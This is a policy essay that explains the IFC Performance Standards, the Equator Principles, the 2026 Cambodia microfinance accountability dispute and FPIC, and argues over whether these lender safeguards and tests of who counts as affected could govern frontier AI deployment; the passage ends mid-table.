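# Consent and affected-community standards from project finance, applied to frontier AI deployment

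## How lenders' safeguards work and why they might fit AI

Project finance is lending for one large project, such as a dam, a mine or a pipeline, which the borrower repays mainly from the project's own revenue. The owners usually set up a separate company to build and run the project, and if it never earns money, the lenders have little else to claim. They therefore look closely at whatever could stop the project and write conditions into the loan, some of which protect the people who live where the project is built. The most widely used of these protections derive from the eight Performance Standards (PS1 to PS8) that the International Finance Corporation (IFC) imposes on the companies it finances. The IFC is the arm of the World Bank Group that lends to and invests in private companies in developing countries.

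Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day and the agents built on them, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own. Like the projects these lenders finance, frontier AI can harm people who had no part in the decision to build it. This similarity is the reason to ask whether the lenders' conditions would suit it.

### One dam loan, from application to complaint

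Suppose a company asks the IFC for a loan to build a hydroelectric dam in a middle-income country. The reservoir would flood the land of 400 farming families. The loan would fall under the sustainability policy that the IFC (2012) adopted for its own staff, and under the Performance Standards that the IFC (2012) issued with it for borrowers.

IFC staff sort the proposal by the harm it could do. Category A covers activities whose possible effects are significant and "diverse, irreversible, or unprecedented". In category B the effects are few, mostly confined to the site and largely reversible, and in category C they are minimal or absent. A further category, FI, covers banks and funds that pass the IFC's money on to others. This dam is in category A because it would put the valley floor under forty metres of water, making farming there impossible. The category determines what the IFC must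 disclose about the loan, and the checks become more thorough as the risk rises.

The company, not the IFC, then assesses the impacts. A new dam with effects on this scale needs a full environmental and social impact assessment that considers alternatives, such as another site or a lower wall. The assessment has to cover the dam's whole "area of influence", which includes access roads and power lines, any works that somebody else pays for but that exist only because of the dam, and the strain the dam adds to a river that other projects already use. The company must also identify people whom the dam would harm more than their neighbours because they are, for instance, poor, old or disabled. It should avoid any harm if it can, otherwise reduce it, and compensate for what remains. The company has to follow this order only as far as is technically and financially feasible, and a cost that would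 make the dam unviable counts against feasibility.

Meanwhile the company must tell the families what it wants to build and for how long, what the risks are and how it plans to address them, how it will consult them and where they can complain. It must do so early, in a language and form they understand, and without intimidation. Because the harm is significant, PS1 also requires "informed consultation and participation", a repeated exchange after which the company incorporates the families' views into its decisions on reducing harm and sharing benefits, and tells them how it did so. IFC staff judge for themselves whether the process has led to "Broad Community Support", which can exist even if some individuals or groups object. The families therefore cannot veto the project. Only Indigenous peoples, and only in certain circumstances, have a claim to free, prior and informed consent (FPIC),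 meaning agreement through their own institutions before the decision and without pressure.

IFC staff also visit the site, interview people and compare the company's plans with the standards. They put whatever is missing into an Environmental and Social Action Plan. The plan might, for example, require replacement fields to be ready before a reservoir fills, with a date and a budget. The IFC makes these actions conditions of its investment, and its board of directors sees them when it votes on the loan. The loan agreement then turns the conditions into covenants, which are the borrower's contractual promises to the lender. The company promises to meet the standards, carry out the plan, report on it and admit IFC visitors.

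Once construction starts, the company reports to the IFC every year and to the families at least once a year, and outside experts verify its monitoring. If the company breaks a promise, the IFC first works with it to fix the problem and only then exercises its contractual remedies "as appropriate", which gives staff a good deal of discretion.

A family whose replacement field is stony can complain through the company's grievance mechanism, which must be free, must not expose the family to retaliation and must not prevent it from going to court. If that fails, the family can take its complaint to the Compliance Advisor Ombudsman (CAO), the IFC's accountability mechanism, which is independent of the staff who made the loan.

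This system is thorough on paper, but it often starts late. The IFC acknowledges in its policy that it frequently joins well after the company has conceived the project, chosen the site and begun work. By then, a family has probably lost its best chance of getting the dam moved elsewhere.

### The eight standards and the banks that adopted them

PS1 contains the procedure just described and applies to every project with environmental or social risks. The other seven standards cover particular kinds of harm and apply where they are relevant to the project.

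| Standard | Subject | What it might cover at the dam |
|---|---|---|
| PS1 | Assessment and management of environmental and social risks | Impact study, consultation, action plan, monitoring, grievances |
| PS2 | Labour and working conditions | Fair terms and safe work for the construction crews |
| PS3 | Resource efficiency and pollution prevention | Fuel, water, waste and emissions |
| PS4 | Community health, safety and security | Dam failure, truck traffic, the conduct of guards |
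| PS5 | Land acquisition and involuntary resettlement | New homes and restored incomes for the families |
| PS6 | Biodiversity and living natural resources | Migrating fish, the forest under the reservoir |
| PS7 | Indigenous peoples | Added protection, including FPIC in some cases |
| PS8 | Cultural heritage | Graves and shrines in the valley |

Commercial banks adopted the standards through the Equator Principles, a voluntary framework for the projects they finance. The idea came from a meeting that the IFC and the Dutch bank ABN AMRO called in London in 2002, according to Devex's *The Equator Principles just turned 15. We should celebrate their impact*. Ten banks signed up when the framework was launched in June 2003, among them Barclays, Citigroup and ABN AMRO itself. According to the signatories' own history of the Equator Principles, the decisive step came in 2006, when they made the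 Performance Standards the main yardstick for projects in low- and middle-income countries and lowered the project-cost threshold from $50 million to $10 million.

Since 2013 the framework has also covered some ordinary corporate loans. It applies when most of the loan relates to a single project under the client's effective control, the total loan and the bank's own commitment are each at least $50 million, and the loan runs for at least two years. Signatories commit to refusing finance for a project whose client "will not, or is unable to, comply", as quoted in ACT Wiki's *Equator Principles*. Each bank decides alone because the signatories rule out collective boycotts of a client or an industry, out of concern for competition law.

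In rich countries, the banks rely on the host country's law instead. Their list of "Designated Countries", whose laws and institutions they deem strong enough to protect people and nature, had 35 members in March 2026, including the United States. A country qualifies by belonging to the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy economies, and being classified as high-income by the World Bank, without the banks examining its laws themselves.

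These safeguards apply widely. The IFC counted 138 Equator signatories in research with the banks' association, which dissolved in 2024. Inclusive Development International's *A Stronger Sustainability Framework at the International Finance Corporation* adds 32 export credit agencies, which governments use to support their exporters.

The current standards took effect in 2012, and the IFC is updating them for the first time. Bank Information Center's *What should IFC prioritize in its updated Sustainability Framework?* reports that the IFC launched the review in 2025 with the Multilateral Investment Guarantee Agency (MIGA), the World Bank Group's insurer of cross-border investments. The IFC's timetable has a dialogue phase ending in December 2026, followed by two rounds of public consultation on a first draft, which the IFC expects to begin in January 2027. No draft text was therefore available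 at the start of December 2026.

Civil society groups have pressed the drafters for stronger FPIC requirements, a separate standard on stakeholder engagement, and clearer guidance on Broad Community Support, according to slides the IFC (2026) showed them in April. AI is not among the themes listed. In June 2026, the boards of the World Bank Group voted to merge the CAO with two sister bodies. *Fragile Remedy, Tempered Hope* (Heinrich Böll Foundation, 2026) links this merger to the revised framework, which will determine which duties the merged body can examine in complaints.

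### How a frontier model reaches people

An AI model affects people through a longer chain of steps than a dam does. The developer, the company that builds the model, first gathers text, images and code that many people produced for other purposes. It trains the model on that data in data centres, which house specialised processors and draw electricity, and often cooling water, from one place. It then tests the model and releases it, either as an online service or as a file for others to download and run. A deployer, the organisation that puts the model to use, builds it into a product or system, such as a clinic's records system, a lender's credit desk or an agent that buys things for a customer. Users ask the model questions or give it tasks, but it also affects outsiders who never use it: the applicant whose loan it scores, or the owner of a website that an agent disrupts. CADE's *OHCHR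 calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle* describes a report by the UN human rights office on states' duties, which uses a similar chain running from design and development through procurement and sale to deployment and operation. The dam had one site and one company, whereas every link in the AI chain may belong to a different firm in a different country, and only the data centre looks much like a financed project.

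### Who has made the comparison

Few writers have applied lenders' safeguards to AI. *AI backlash is brewing* (2026), from the think tank Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB), starts from the AI side and treats protests against data centres and unease about frontier models as one failure of governance. In its account, companies building data centres consult residents and then carry on as before, while a very small number of people make decisions about frontier technology that has effects across borders. For data centres, IHRB recommends community benefit agreements, contracts that give neighbours enforceable promises on matters such as jobs and pollution, but warns that these depend on the neighbours' bargaining power. For frontier models, it recommends shared safety standards, disclosure of risks before deployment and independent audits. It compares AI with unnamed "other industries"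 and the trade liberalisation of the 1990s, but does not mention the Performance Standards or the Equator Principles.

The closest match is an older proposal from inside the IFC. In *Developing Artificial Intelligence Sustainably*, Myers and Nejkov (2020) proposed a code of conduct for AI and other disruptive technologies. Both were IFC lawyers, writing in their own name, and they believed that the code reflected values "implicit" in the Performance Standards. Three of its twelve principles are core values (benefit, inclusiveness and fairness). Six are safeguards, including transparency, informed consent and accountability. The other three concern management, and one of them scales the duties to the risk and the size of the firm. The code shares much with the dam loan, including information for affected communities, the sequence of avoiding, minimising and mitigating harm, and a route to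 redress. However, its consent principle gives people the right to agree "before using the technology", which protects only users. The code as drafted therefore doesn't require consent from the loan applicant or the website owner, who don't use the technology, whereas the dam's lender tells the company to consult people in the valley who are outside the deal.

A third group of works focuses on development lenders. Guarini Global's *Digitalization as Development* examines how the IFC's methods for assessing risk and repairing harm handle digital technologies, and proposes changes. *Development Finance Institutions and Digital Risks*, from the UN human rights office (OHCHR), urges development lenders to adopt enforceable standards for the digital risks in projects they support. BMZ Digital's *Digital Rights Check for Development Finance* is a tool that adds questions about digital products,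 including AI, to a lender's usual due diligence. All three concern technology that a development bank is already funding or using. None addresses whether a frontier developer without a development bank's backing should meet the same standards, so extending the standards to such developers is an inference from the lending record.

### The argument in five premises

Laid out in steps, the case for carrying the standards over runs as follows:

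1. The activity puts serious costs on people who did not choose it.
2. The gains go largely to others.
3. Local law protects those people poorly.
4. Some party has the power to set conditions on the activity.
5. Conditions of the lenders' kind do protect people.

If all five premises hold for frontier AI, the party in premise 4 ought to impose conditions of that kind. The underlying moral idea is not specific to dams. The IFC commits itself in its 2012 policy to the idea that the costs of economic development should not fall disproportionately on the poor or vulnerable.

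Premise 1 is well supported for data centres, where IHRB reports higher utility costs, water stress and environmental damage for people nearby. It is harder to establish for the models themselves. IHRB says AI systems affect people "often without their knowledge or consent", but it also acknowledges that many of the most significant risks are difficult to quantify, unlike flooded fields, which a surveyor can count.

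On the second premise, IHRB argues that the aggregate benefits of AI hide local losses, as the gains from trade did in the 1990s, but it offers no figures. The claim is plausible for a data centre, whose neighbours bear the strain on water and power while its customers can live anywhere. It is less obvious for a model, because people who lose work to it may also use it.

The evidence for premise 3 comes mostly from poorer countries. The Danish Institute for Human Rights' *Development finance for digitalisation* describes digital investment in Sub-Saharan Africa as growing in an "under-regulated and under-protected space", and Myers and Nejkov described markets where the IFC's clients move faster than regulators. IHRB gives one example from richer countries, where technology companies successfully lobbied for provisions in EU law that keep data on the energy and water use of individual data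 centres from the people living beside them. This gap is real but narrow, and it does not show that European law protects those people poorly in general.

The dam's lender can set conditions because the company needs its money, but lenders do not always use that power. EarthRights' *It is time to stop weaponizing risk to resist reform* cites a CAO analysis of compliance cases in which the IFC and MIGA themselves thought the client's environmental and social measures inadequate. The two institutions used clauses that tie payment to the action plan in only 23% of those cases. With frontier models, it is harder to identify who could set conditions at all. IHRB locates the power in a handful of AI companies, the same companies that the conditions would have to bind. A data centre may have a lender with power like that of the dam's lender, but a developer that pays for training out of revenue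 and share sales may have nobody in that position.

The proposal depends on the claim that the standards work, but the evidence for it is thin. In *ESG Policies and Standards*, the IFC credits the Performance Standards with a "major positive impact" and estimates that investments of $4.5 trillion over a decade followed them or principles they inspired. That figure measures how far the standards have spread, not whether they left affected communities better off. Accountability Counsel's *IFC's Performance Standards Need Community-Led Accountability* (2025) objects that the IFC has never measured the net impact of its projects and so does not know whether its rules have worked.

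Individual cases are discouraging. At an April 2025 panel, summarized in Bretton Woods Project's *IFC Sustainability Framework Review* (2025), Natalie Bugalski of Inclusive Development International described an IFC-financed bauxite mine in Guinea where villagers were neither fully informed nor fairly paid. Bishwash Nepali, who works with communities near the Upper Trishuli-1 hydropower project in Nepal, said people there never received basic translations of the project documents. The IFC's representative, Justin Pooley, admitted that the institution has struggled to turn policy into practice. Some of the weakness lies in the drafting. According to Centre for Financial Accountability's *IFC Sustainability Framework Review*, duties that look mandatory are limited to what the client's "management control or influence" allows and to "commercially reasonable efforts".

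Critics chose these examples because they went wrong, and they don't show how the same villages would have fared without any standards. Nobody seems to have made that comparison. The texts do establish that the families in the valley are entitled to a study, a plan that the lender can enforce and two places to complain, and many of them would otherwise have had none of these. An advocate of applying the standards to AI can defend premise 5 as a claim about these procedures. The data to support the stronger claim, that the standards reliably keep people from harm, is lacking.

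### The case for leaving it to law and elections

Someone could accept most of the above and still think it a mistake to apply lenders' safeguards to AI. The benefits of AI are wide. Myers and Nejkov themselves class it with electricity and the internet, general-purpose technologies that raise growth across whole economies, and no one consulted every affected village before electrification. Delay also harms people who are harder to identify than a flooded farmer, such as patients who would have had a better diagnosis or pupils who would have had a tutor. And unlike the families in the valley, most people who deal with a model have chosen to and can stop at any time.

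The argument continues that people who did not choose can turn to courts and parliaments. Lenders' standards are a substitute for these institutions where people cannot rely on them, and the Equator banks acknowledge this by falling back on national law in Designated Countries. Voters can change that law if they dislike the results. IHRB itself notes that American lawmakers have proposed a federal moratorium on certain new data centres until their effects have been assessed, so the political process seems to be working. A consent procedure run by banks or AI companies would not be accountable to voters, and it might let a well-organised local group block something that most of the country wants.

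This argument is probably right for ordinary users in a working democracy. Its appeal to wide benefits is weaker than it seems, because a dam may also power half a country, and the IFC still asks how it will affect people in the valley. Its appeal to choice doesn't apply to outsiders. Elections help outsiders only if they can vote for the government that has authority over both the developer and the deployer. If an American AI agent empties a Kenyan's bank account, the Kenyan has no vote in the United States. The Equator banks' confidence in American law is based on national income and OECD membership, neither of which shows how that law treats harm done by software to someone abroad.

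## Who counts as affected

The lenders' standards offer local people many protections, from early information about a project to a free complaints procedure, but nearly all of these apply only to people who count as affected by the project. That test works much better for a dam than for software. The Kenyan whose bank account an American AI agent has emptied would have to pass it before the rest of the standards could help.

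### The definition in PS1

In PS1, the IFC defines Affected Communities as "local communities directly affected by the project". The 400 families in the valley qualify. The ministry that licenses the dam, a campaign group in the capital and a neighbouring mine are "other stakeholders", meaning they have an interest in the project but it doesn't affect them directly. PS1 has no category for customers, such as a factory that buys the dam's electricity, and everyone else in the country counts as the public.

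"Rights-holder" is a wider term from human rights work for anyone whose human rights an activity could infringe, wherever they live. If police arrest a journalist in the capital for writing about the dam, the journalist is a rights-holder but not a member of an Affected Community. PS1's general principle that business should respect human rights has no geographic limit, but the company owes most of its detailed duties only to the Affected Communities. It must consult them, report back to them and set up a grievance mechanism mainly for their use. For everyone else, it needs only a procedure for receiving and assessing messages and tracking its responses, "if any".

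The company looks for affected people within the project's area of influence. This area includes the dam, its roads and power lines, and the river it shares with other projects. It also includes "unplanned but predictable developments" that the project causes later or elsewhere, such as a settlement that grows along the access road. If a third party causes harm inside the area, the company has to address it only in proportion to its control and influence over that party.

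The definition therefore depends heavily on place. A company has to map an area of influence and identify Affected Communities and vulnerable people only where a project has specific physical facilities or features that are likely to cause impacts. A broader sentence in PS1 requires the company to consider, for any project, all relevant risks and "those who are likely to be affected" by them, without mentioning where those people live. This wording mattered a great deal in Cambodia, where the harm came from a product that reached people through a chain of other companies.

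### Eighteen borrowers in Cambodia

Microfinance means small loans and other banking services for people whom ordinary banks turn away. Cambodia has more microfinance borrowers per head than any other country, according to CAO's *Compliance Investigation Report Regarding IFC's Exposure to Financial Institutions in Cambodia* (2025). The average loan there grew from $409 in 2006, about two-thirds of annual output per person, to $4,578 in 2023, nearly twice annual output per person. Borrowers most often use their land titles as security.

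The case concerns 13 IFC investments, made between 2004 and 2021, that exposed the IFC to six Cambodian lenders. The IFC invested directly in ACLEDA, Amret and Hattha Bank, and was exposed to LOLC, Prasac and Sathapana through funds. Investing through a fund could put several intermediaries between the IFC and a borrower. In 2012, for example, the IFC approved up to $20 million for MIFA, a fund managed by the investment firm BlueOrchard. MIFA lent to Sathapana in 2018, and Sathapana lent to about 600,000 clients through 175 branches.

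In February 2022, two Cambodian NGOs, LICADHO and Equitable Cambodia, complained to the CAO on behalf of 19 borrowers, one of whom later dropped out of contact. They alleged that lenders had made loans without properly checking whether people could repay. When payments were late, they said, loan officers pressed borrowers to take on more debt, sell their land or take their children out of school to work. The borrowers feared reprisals and asked the CAO to keep their names secret.

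The two sides could not agree on mediation, and in June 2023 the CAO decided to investigate. IFC management asked the board to review that decision, arguing that harm to borrowers fell outside the policies the CAO enforces. Management withdrew the request a month later, but the same argument came up again.

The CAO's investigators spent three weeks in Cambodia in spring 2024 and interviewed all 18 households. They also visited eight branches, questioned 28 managers and officers there, interviewed 36 IFC employees and telephoned 30 other borrowers, five per lender, whom they had picked at random from lists the lenders supplied. The 18 complainants described these harms:

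- Fifteen had lost income after selling farmland or other productive assets to repay their debts.
- Ten had taken children out of school, and all of those children, aged 13 to 17, had gone to work.
- Six had cut the quantity or quality of their household's meals.
- Twelve had put off medical treatment or suffered effects on their mental health, including in some cases suicidal thoughts or attempts.
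- Seventeen said that lenders' staff had threatened them, for example with the police, the courts or the loss of their home.
- Seven, all Indigenous, had sold plots that overlapped with their community's land, two of them to outsiders.

These are the borrowers' own accounts. The CAO found them credible partly because they matched independent research, including a 2022 study for the German government that linked debt to smaller meals, land sales and children leaving school. IFC management later objected that most of the borrowers had no formal papers proving the land sales, and that the lenders, who never learned who the complainants were, could not check the files or respond. This is a real weakness, because the evidence doesn't establish how much of any one family's loss came from a particular lender's conduct.

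The findings about the IFC itself are better supported, because they rest largely on its own records. IFC staff rated all 13 investments as medium or low risk without considering the danger to vulnerable borrowers. Where they looked at complaints procedures at all, they generally confirmed that the lender had one without checking whether it worked. Amret told the IFC that it had received no grievances between 2014 and 2018. But the IFC also received figures through Advans, a holding company that also owned shares in Amret, showing thousands of complaints and inquiries at Amret in 2015 alone. The CAO found nothing in the IFC's supervision records addressing this discrepancy. IFC staff also rated Hattha Bank's complaints procedure as satisfactory for years, then in 2021 made a new loan conditional on the bank setting one up.

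The IFC, too, already knew of the danger. A World Bank-funded assessment in 2009 called borrowers' inability to repay "a grave concern for the poor and vulnerable", the IFC itself warned of excessive debt in a 2015 policy paper, and a study it commissioned found the market saturated in 2020.

The CAO concluded that the IFC had failed to comply with its Sustainability Policy. The IFC had not required lenders to identify and protect vulnerable borrowers, kept their lending from encroaching on Indigenous land without consent, or made sure that borrowers could complain safely and effectively. The CAO also found that the harm to all 18 was related to these failures, but it credited microfinance with raising living standards for many poor households.

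### Neighbours or customers

In its *Management Report in Relation to the CAO Compliance Investigation Report* (5 February 2026), IFC management accepted that the harms were serious but denied that they fell under the Sustainability Framework, which consists of IFC's 2012 policy, its Performance Standards and its disclosure rules. The framework defines a social impact as one on the "surrounding community and workers" and does not list customers among the people a client must protect.

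Management also argued that the business activity the IFC was financing through a microloan is whatever the borrower does with the money. If a farmer borrows to plant cassava, the activity is growing cassava, not the lending. On this reading, the framework would protect a neighbour if the farmer's pesticides polluted their stream, but not the farmer if they had to sell the field to repay the loan.

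Management said this was deliberate, because the IFC handles risks to borrowers through a separate consumer protection system. Before investing, IFC staff review a lender's policies on matters such as excessive debt and collection practices, and they write commitments on these into some contracts. Management added that other development banks make a similar distinction. The European Bank for Reconstruction and Development and the Asian Development Bank consider consumer protection in their environmental and social rules only where it concerns product safety, though the European Investment Bank has gone further since 2022. Management also argued that the CAO may judge whether the IFC followed its policies but not whether those policies are good enough. In management's view, if the CAO treated everything the framework doesn't exclude as included, it would be rewriting the rules and retroactively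 finding the IFC in breach of them.

The CAO answered that the framework applies to all the environmental and social risks of every IFC investment unless it specifically excludes them, and that this includes "unique impacts" the text doesn't mention. Nothing in the framework excludes borrowers. The CAO relied on the looser sentence in PS1 about people likely to be affected, and on the IFC's commitment that the costs of development should not fall disproportionately on the poor. It had also found the separate consumer protection system too weak to protect borrowers in the framework's place. IFC staff read lenders' policies but did not verify that the lenders followed them, and did not monitor compliance after investing. Management disputes this and describes annual visits and checks of sample loan files, but has conceded that its monitoring needs strengthening.

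The wording partly supports both sides. Management is right that the definition of an impact refers to a project's surroundings and workforce. It could also have added that the PS1 duty to identify vulnerable people, which the CAO cited too, applies only where a project has specific physical features likely to cause harm, and a loan has none. The CAO has the better argument about purpose. The framework is supposed to prevent loss of land and income, and it makes little difference to farmers whether they lose a field to a reservoir or to a debt. But a rule that covers everything it doesn't exclude has no obvious limit. The CAO accepts that its reading would include the users of any service the IFC finances, such as education or transport. The same logic would include phone company customers who can't pay their bills.

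Management's other main argument was that no individual loan could be singled out as the cause of the complainants' excessive debt. All 18 had also borrowed from lenders with no link to the IFC, and some of the loans dated back to 2007. They spoke of droughts, floods, falling crop prices and the pandemic. The IFC's clients had not seized or sold anyone's land, although most of the borrowers said they had felt pressure to sell it themselves.

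The CAO had used a less demanding test, which required only that the harm be related to what the IFC had failed to do, not that one loan, or the IFC's clients alone, had ruined a family. PS1 already takes a similar approach to shared physical harm. If six factories discharge waste into a river, a client that builds a seventh has to assess what it adds, and the people downstream still count as affected. The number of lenders is a good reason to limit how much each of them owes, but it doesn't mean the borrower was unaffected.

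### The board's decision

The board sided with management, deciding on 23 June that there had been "no policy noncompliance", according to a statement published the next day (IFC 2026). But it approved a "Special Management Action Plan" for the 18 complainants, although management's February report had declined to offer any formal plan. The IFC will hire a local facilitator to help them seek restructured loans, deferred repayments or lower interest, and use Cambodia's complaint and mediation services. It will also support efforts to create a financial ombudsman and improve training for about 65,000 credit officers.

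The CAO had also recommended help for other indebted customers of the same lenders, with debt forgiveness and livelihood support among the options. Management replied that these two options went beyond what Cambodian restructuring rules allow, and that a programme for all borrowers would undermine the lenders' own complaints systems. But management had reported that only one of the 18 had known about and used such a system.

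On 6 July, the CAO (2026) published the rest of the board's instructions, which described the special plan as an exception that did not imply any breach of policy. The board told the CAO to suspend its other cases on consumer protection in microfinance and accept no new ones until the board had discussed the policy. The CAO was also to ask 11 other Cambodian complainants whether they would take the same support instead of an investigation. The CAO's notice listed ten related cases, nine in Cambodia and one in Rwanda. The board's decision about 18 people therefore closed the CAO, at least for now, to all microfinance borrowers with consumer protection complaints.

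The CAO's director general, Janine Ferretti, resigned the day after the board's statement. Ferretti's *Announcement of Resignation of CAO Director General, Janine Ferretti* (2026) said the decision to leave came "in the wake of the Board's decision, and after careful reflection", but did not criticise the board directly. ICIJ's *International Finance Corporation watchdog in turmoil following scathing report on microfinance* (2026) described the CAO as "plunged into crisis".

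In its defence, the board pointed to the loans' benefits. The IFC's Cambodian clients have reached more than 400,000 microenterprises and 1.7 million farmers, and 1.3 billion adults worldwide still have no bank account. The CAO's report also cites a 2021 MIFA survey in which at least 72% of Cambodian respondents said that loans had improved their lives. These figures help to justify investing in microfinance, but they don't settle whether a borrower who loses land counts as affected. A dam's lender would still count the valley families as affected even if the dam lit a million homes. Management made a stronger, narrower argument that an enforcement body should not extend the rules it enforces.

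Critics objected mainly to who had made the decision. Bank Information Center's *Statement on the World Bank Group Board's Interference with Independent Accountability* (2026) called it unprecedented and "a coup against the CAO", and argued that the board had freed management from any obligation to repair the harm. The special plan only partly answers that last charge, because the IFC now gives the help as an exception rather than a duty. Human Rights Watch (2026) noted that the plan helps the complainants use the country's existing complaint procedures. More than 100 organisations and experts joined the protest, according to Accountability Counsel's *World Bank Board Destroys Trust in Its Accountability System* (2026). In an August joint statement, published as CENTRAL's *Indigenous Communities, CSOs Tell World Bank* (2026), Cambodian Indigenous communities and their supporters called on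 the board to reverse the decision.

The board has promised to consider during the current review whether the framework should cover any part of financial consumer protection. A researcher's May 2026 submission, listed as a background document in FinDev Gateway's *Joint Statement Responds to IFC Board Decisions on Cambodia Microfinance*, recommends that the IFC explicitly include risks to borrowers, including excessive debt, in its checks on the lenders it finances. That would answer management's objection about retroactive rules, at least for future loans.

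### A patient, a job applicant and a shop owner

Neither the CAO nor IFC management was writing about AI, so any lesson for it is an inference from their dispute. The chain is similar, though. An investor finances a developer, the developer supplies a deployer, and the end user is whoever gives the model a task, often one of the deployer's employees or customers. The person who comes to harm may be none of these. Consider three imaginary people:

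- A patient visits a clinic where the doctor uses a model to summarise medical records. The summary omits an allergy, and the doctor prescribes the wrong drug.
- A job applicant sends a CV to a company that screens candidates with a model. The model marks down anyone with a long gap in employment, and the applicant never hears back.
- A shop owner sells shoes online. A stranger tells an agent to secure a scarce pair, and the agent places 300 orders and cancels 299 of them, by which time the shop has turned real customers away.

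A developer could defend itself in each case much as IFC management did, by arguing that the clinic chose to rely on summaries its doctor could have checked against the full record, the employer chose whom to reject, and the stranger gave the agent its task. These points may be true, but as with the factories on the river, they matter for dividing responsibility, not for deciding whether the patient was affected. PS1 would divide responsibility by control and influence. The developer can correct a fault in the model for every clinic at once, while only the clinic can make its doctors check the record.

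Under the cassava argument, if the activity that counts is the end use, the stranger with the agent is in the position of the farmer, and the shop owner is in the position of the neighbour with the polluted stream. Management's reasoning excludes customers, so it doesn't exclude the shop owner, who isn't one. However, the word "surrounding" does exclude the shop owner, because the shop may be on another continent.

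Whether these three people count as affected depends on the test. The table compares tests based on place (as in most of PS1), the product (close to the CAO's reading) and foreseeable harm.

| Person | Place-based test | Product-based test | Foreseeable-harm test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | No | Yes | Yes, if models are known to omit such details |
| Job applicant | No | Only if it covers people on whom others use the model | Yes, if checks would have revealed the pattern |
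| Shop owner | No | No | Yes, if agents are known to order in bulk and cancel |

A place-based test counts people whose surroundings a project changes. It would include the neighbours of the data centre where the model runs. If the patient lived next door, it would include them too, but only for noise or water use. The test's great advantage is that a company can list these people before it builds anything and invite them all to a meeting. However, the test misses almost all the harm that a model does through its answers and actions.

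Under a product-based test, anyone who receives the product or service counts as affected, however many companies stand in between. The CAO's reading covers users of any service the IFC finances, so it would include the patient if the IFC had financed the clinic. Only the employer uses the screening service, so the test would include the job applicant only if it also covered people on whom someone else uses a model. Even then, it would miss the shop owner, because the agent only went to the shop to do its task.

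The main drawback of this test is that it covers so many people. A widely used model may affect millions of patients and applicants whom the developer can't identify without medical records and job applications that the clinic and the employer should not hand over. Sampling might avoid this problem. The CAO recommended that the IFC make lenders include in their annual reports profiles of a representative sample of borrowers, with their debts and signs of distress. A deployer could similarly report on an anonymous sample of the applicants it rejected, so that the developer would learn about the harm without learning their names.

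A product-based test also risks duplicating other law. Medical regulators already protect patients, and employment law protects applicants, so management has some reason to prefer a separate system. But a separate system protects people only if they know they can use it. Most of the Cambodian borrowers did not know this, and an applicant who does not know that a model read their CV is even worse off.

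A foreseeable-harm test counts anyone in a group that a competent developer or deployer could have predicted the model would harm. It is the only one of the three tests that can include the shop owner. PS1 already has some of the language for this test. It allows for "unplanned but predictable developments" in other locations and describes good industry practice as the "skill, diligence, prudence, and foresight" expected of experienced professionals. That professional standard matters because a test based only on what a company knew would reward the company that did the least testing.

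A foreseeability test would create uncertainty about who counts as affected. When millions of people use a model, some harm to almost any group is foreseeable, so the test would need a threshold of severity or likelihood to be workable. It could also lead reviewers to judge a developer's decisions in hindsight. The CAO's policy forbids findings that depend on hindsight, and in Cambodia its investigators could cite warnings from 2009, 2015 and 2020 that the IFC already had when it made later investments. A complainant against a developer would need similar evidence, much of which would be in the developer's unpublished test results.

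Consultation and complaints don't need the same test for who counts as affected. A company can consult only people it can find in advance. For data centres, that favours choosing people by where they live, and for models, it favours talking to groups that represent patients or job seekers. A complaints body hears from people after they are injured and can then ask whether the harm was foreseeable. PS1 uses the same definition of Affected Communities for both, which works for people who live in one valley but would leave the shop owner with neither consultation nor a way to complain. Rules for AI should separate the two and state clearly whether they cover customers, people on whom others use a model, and outsiders. The text at issue in the Cambodian case didn't mention the borrowers, and they waited more than four years to learn that it didn't cover them.

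## Free, prior and informed consent

Indigenous peoples are the only people affected by a project who can claim free, prior and informed consent (FPIC), and PS7 gives them that claim in four circumstances. Three concern land or cultural sites. The fourth is the commercial use of a people's knowledge, and it could apply to AI training data.

### What the four words mean

FPIC gets most of its authority from two international texts. The International Labour Organization's Convention 169, a 1989 treaty, binds only the countries that have ratified it. It calls for "free and informed consent" when a government wants to relocate an Indigenous people. The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the General Assembly adopted in 2007, uses the full phrase and applies it more widely, but it isn't a treaty. Neither text defines the terms it uses, and the legal scholar Olmos Giupponi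 notes that countries have never agreed on a definition.

Practitioners mostly rely on an understanding that the UN Permanent Forum on Indigenous Issues endorsed in 2005. FAO's *Free Prior and Informed Consent*, a manual that the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization wrote with six aid organisations, builds on it as follows:

- **Free** means that the people decide without coercion, bribery or manipulation, and that they set the process and the timetable themselves.
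- **Prior** means that the company asks before anyone authorises or starts the work, and early enough for the people to analyse the plan and decide according to their own customs.
- **Informed** means that the people receive accurate information in their own language about the project's size, duration, reversibility, benefits and risks, and about what happens if they refuse.
- **Consent** is a collective decision, by consensus or majority as custom dictates. It can be yes, no or yes with conditions, and the people can withdraw it later.

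The manual's example of a refusal comes from the Niyamgiri hills in eastern India, where the company Vedanta/Sterlite wanted to mine bauxite. In 2013 India's Supreme Court left the decision to the village councils of the Dongria and Kutia Kondh peoples and barred the mine's promoters from going near the meetings. The charity ActionAid had already handed out leaflets and posters in the local language. Twelve councils met over more than a month, in heavy rain and during a busy farming season, and all of them refused. The villagers could enforce their refusal because the court backed it. This account comes from ActionAid, which helped run the process, but the result is clear enough.

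### When PS7 requires consent

PS7, the IFC's standard on Indigenous peoples, covers groups with a distinct identity and a collective attachment to a particular territory. It can also cover groups that lost their territory within their members' lifetime, for example through war or a government resettlement programme. A company must obtain FPIC from such a group if it proposes to do any of the following:

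- build on land that the group traditionally owns or uses, or commercially develop the natural resources there, where it can expect to cause harm;
- move the group off communally held land, when no feasible design would avoid this;
- significantly and unavoidably damage cultural heritage that is essential to the group's identity or spiritual life, such as a sacred grove;
- use the group's cultural heritage, including its "knowledge, innovations, or practices", for commercial purposes.

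To show that it has consent, the company must negotiate in good faith and document both a process that the two sides accepted and evidence that they reached agreement. It must also hire outside experts to help identify the risks. FPIC "does not necessarily require unanimity", and a company can have it even when individuals or whole groups within the community explicitly disagree. According to a footnote, the process only has to give people time to reach conclusions that most participants consider legitimate.

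PS7 has no procedure for withdrawing consent, which makes it weaker than the FAO's definition on this point. The company must keep consulting the group throughout the project, but a group that changes its mind after construction starts has to rely on its agreement with the company.

### How FPIC differs from other kinds of approval

Companies and lenders use several other terms that sound like consent. These terms differ mainly in who decides and what happens after a refusal.

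| Term | Who decides | What a refusal does |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation | The company or government, after hearing people's views | Nothing by itself |
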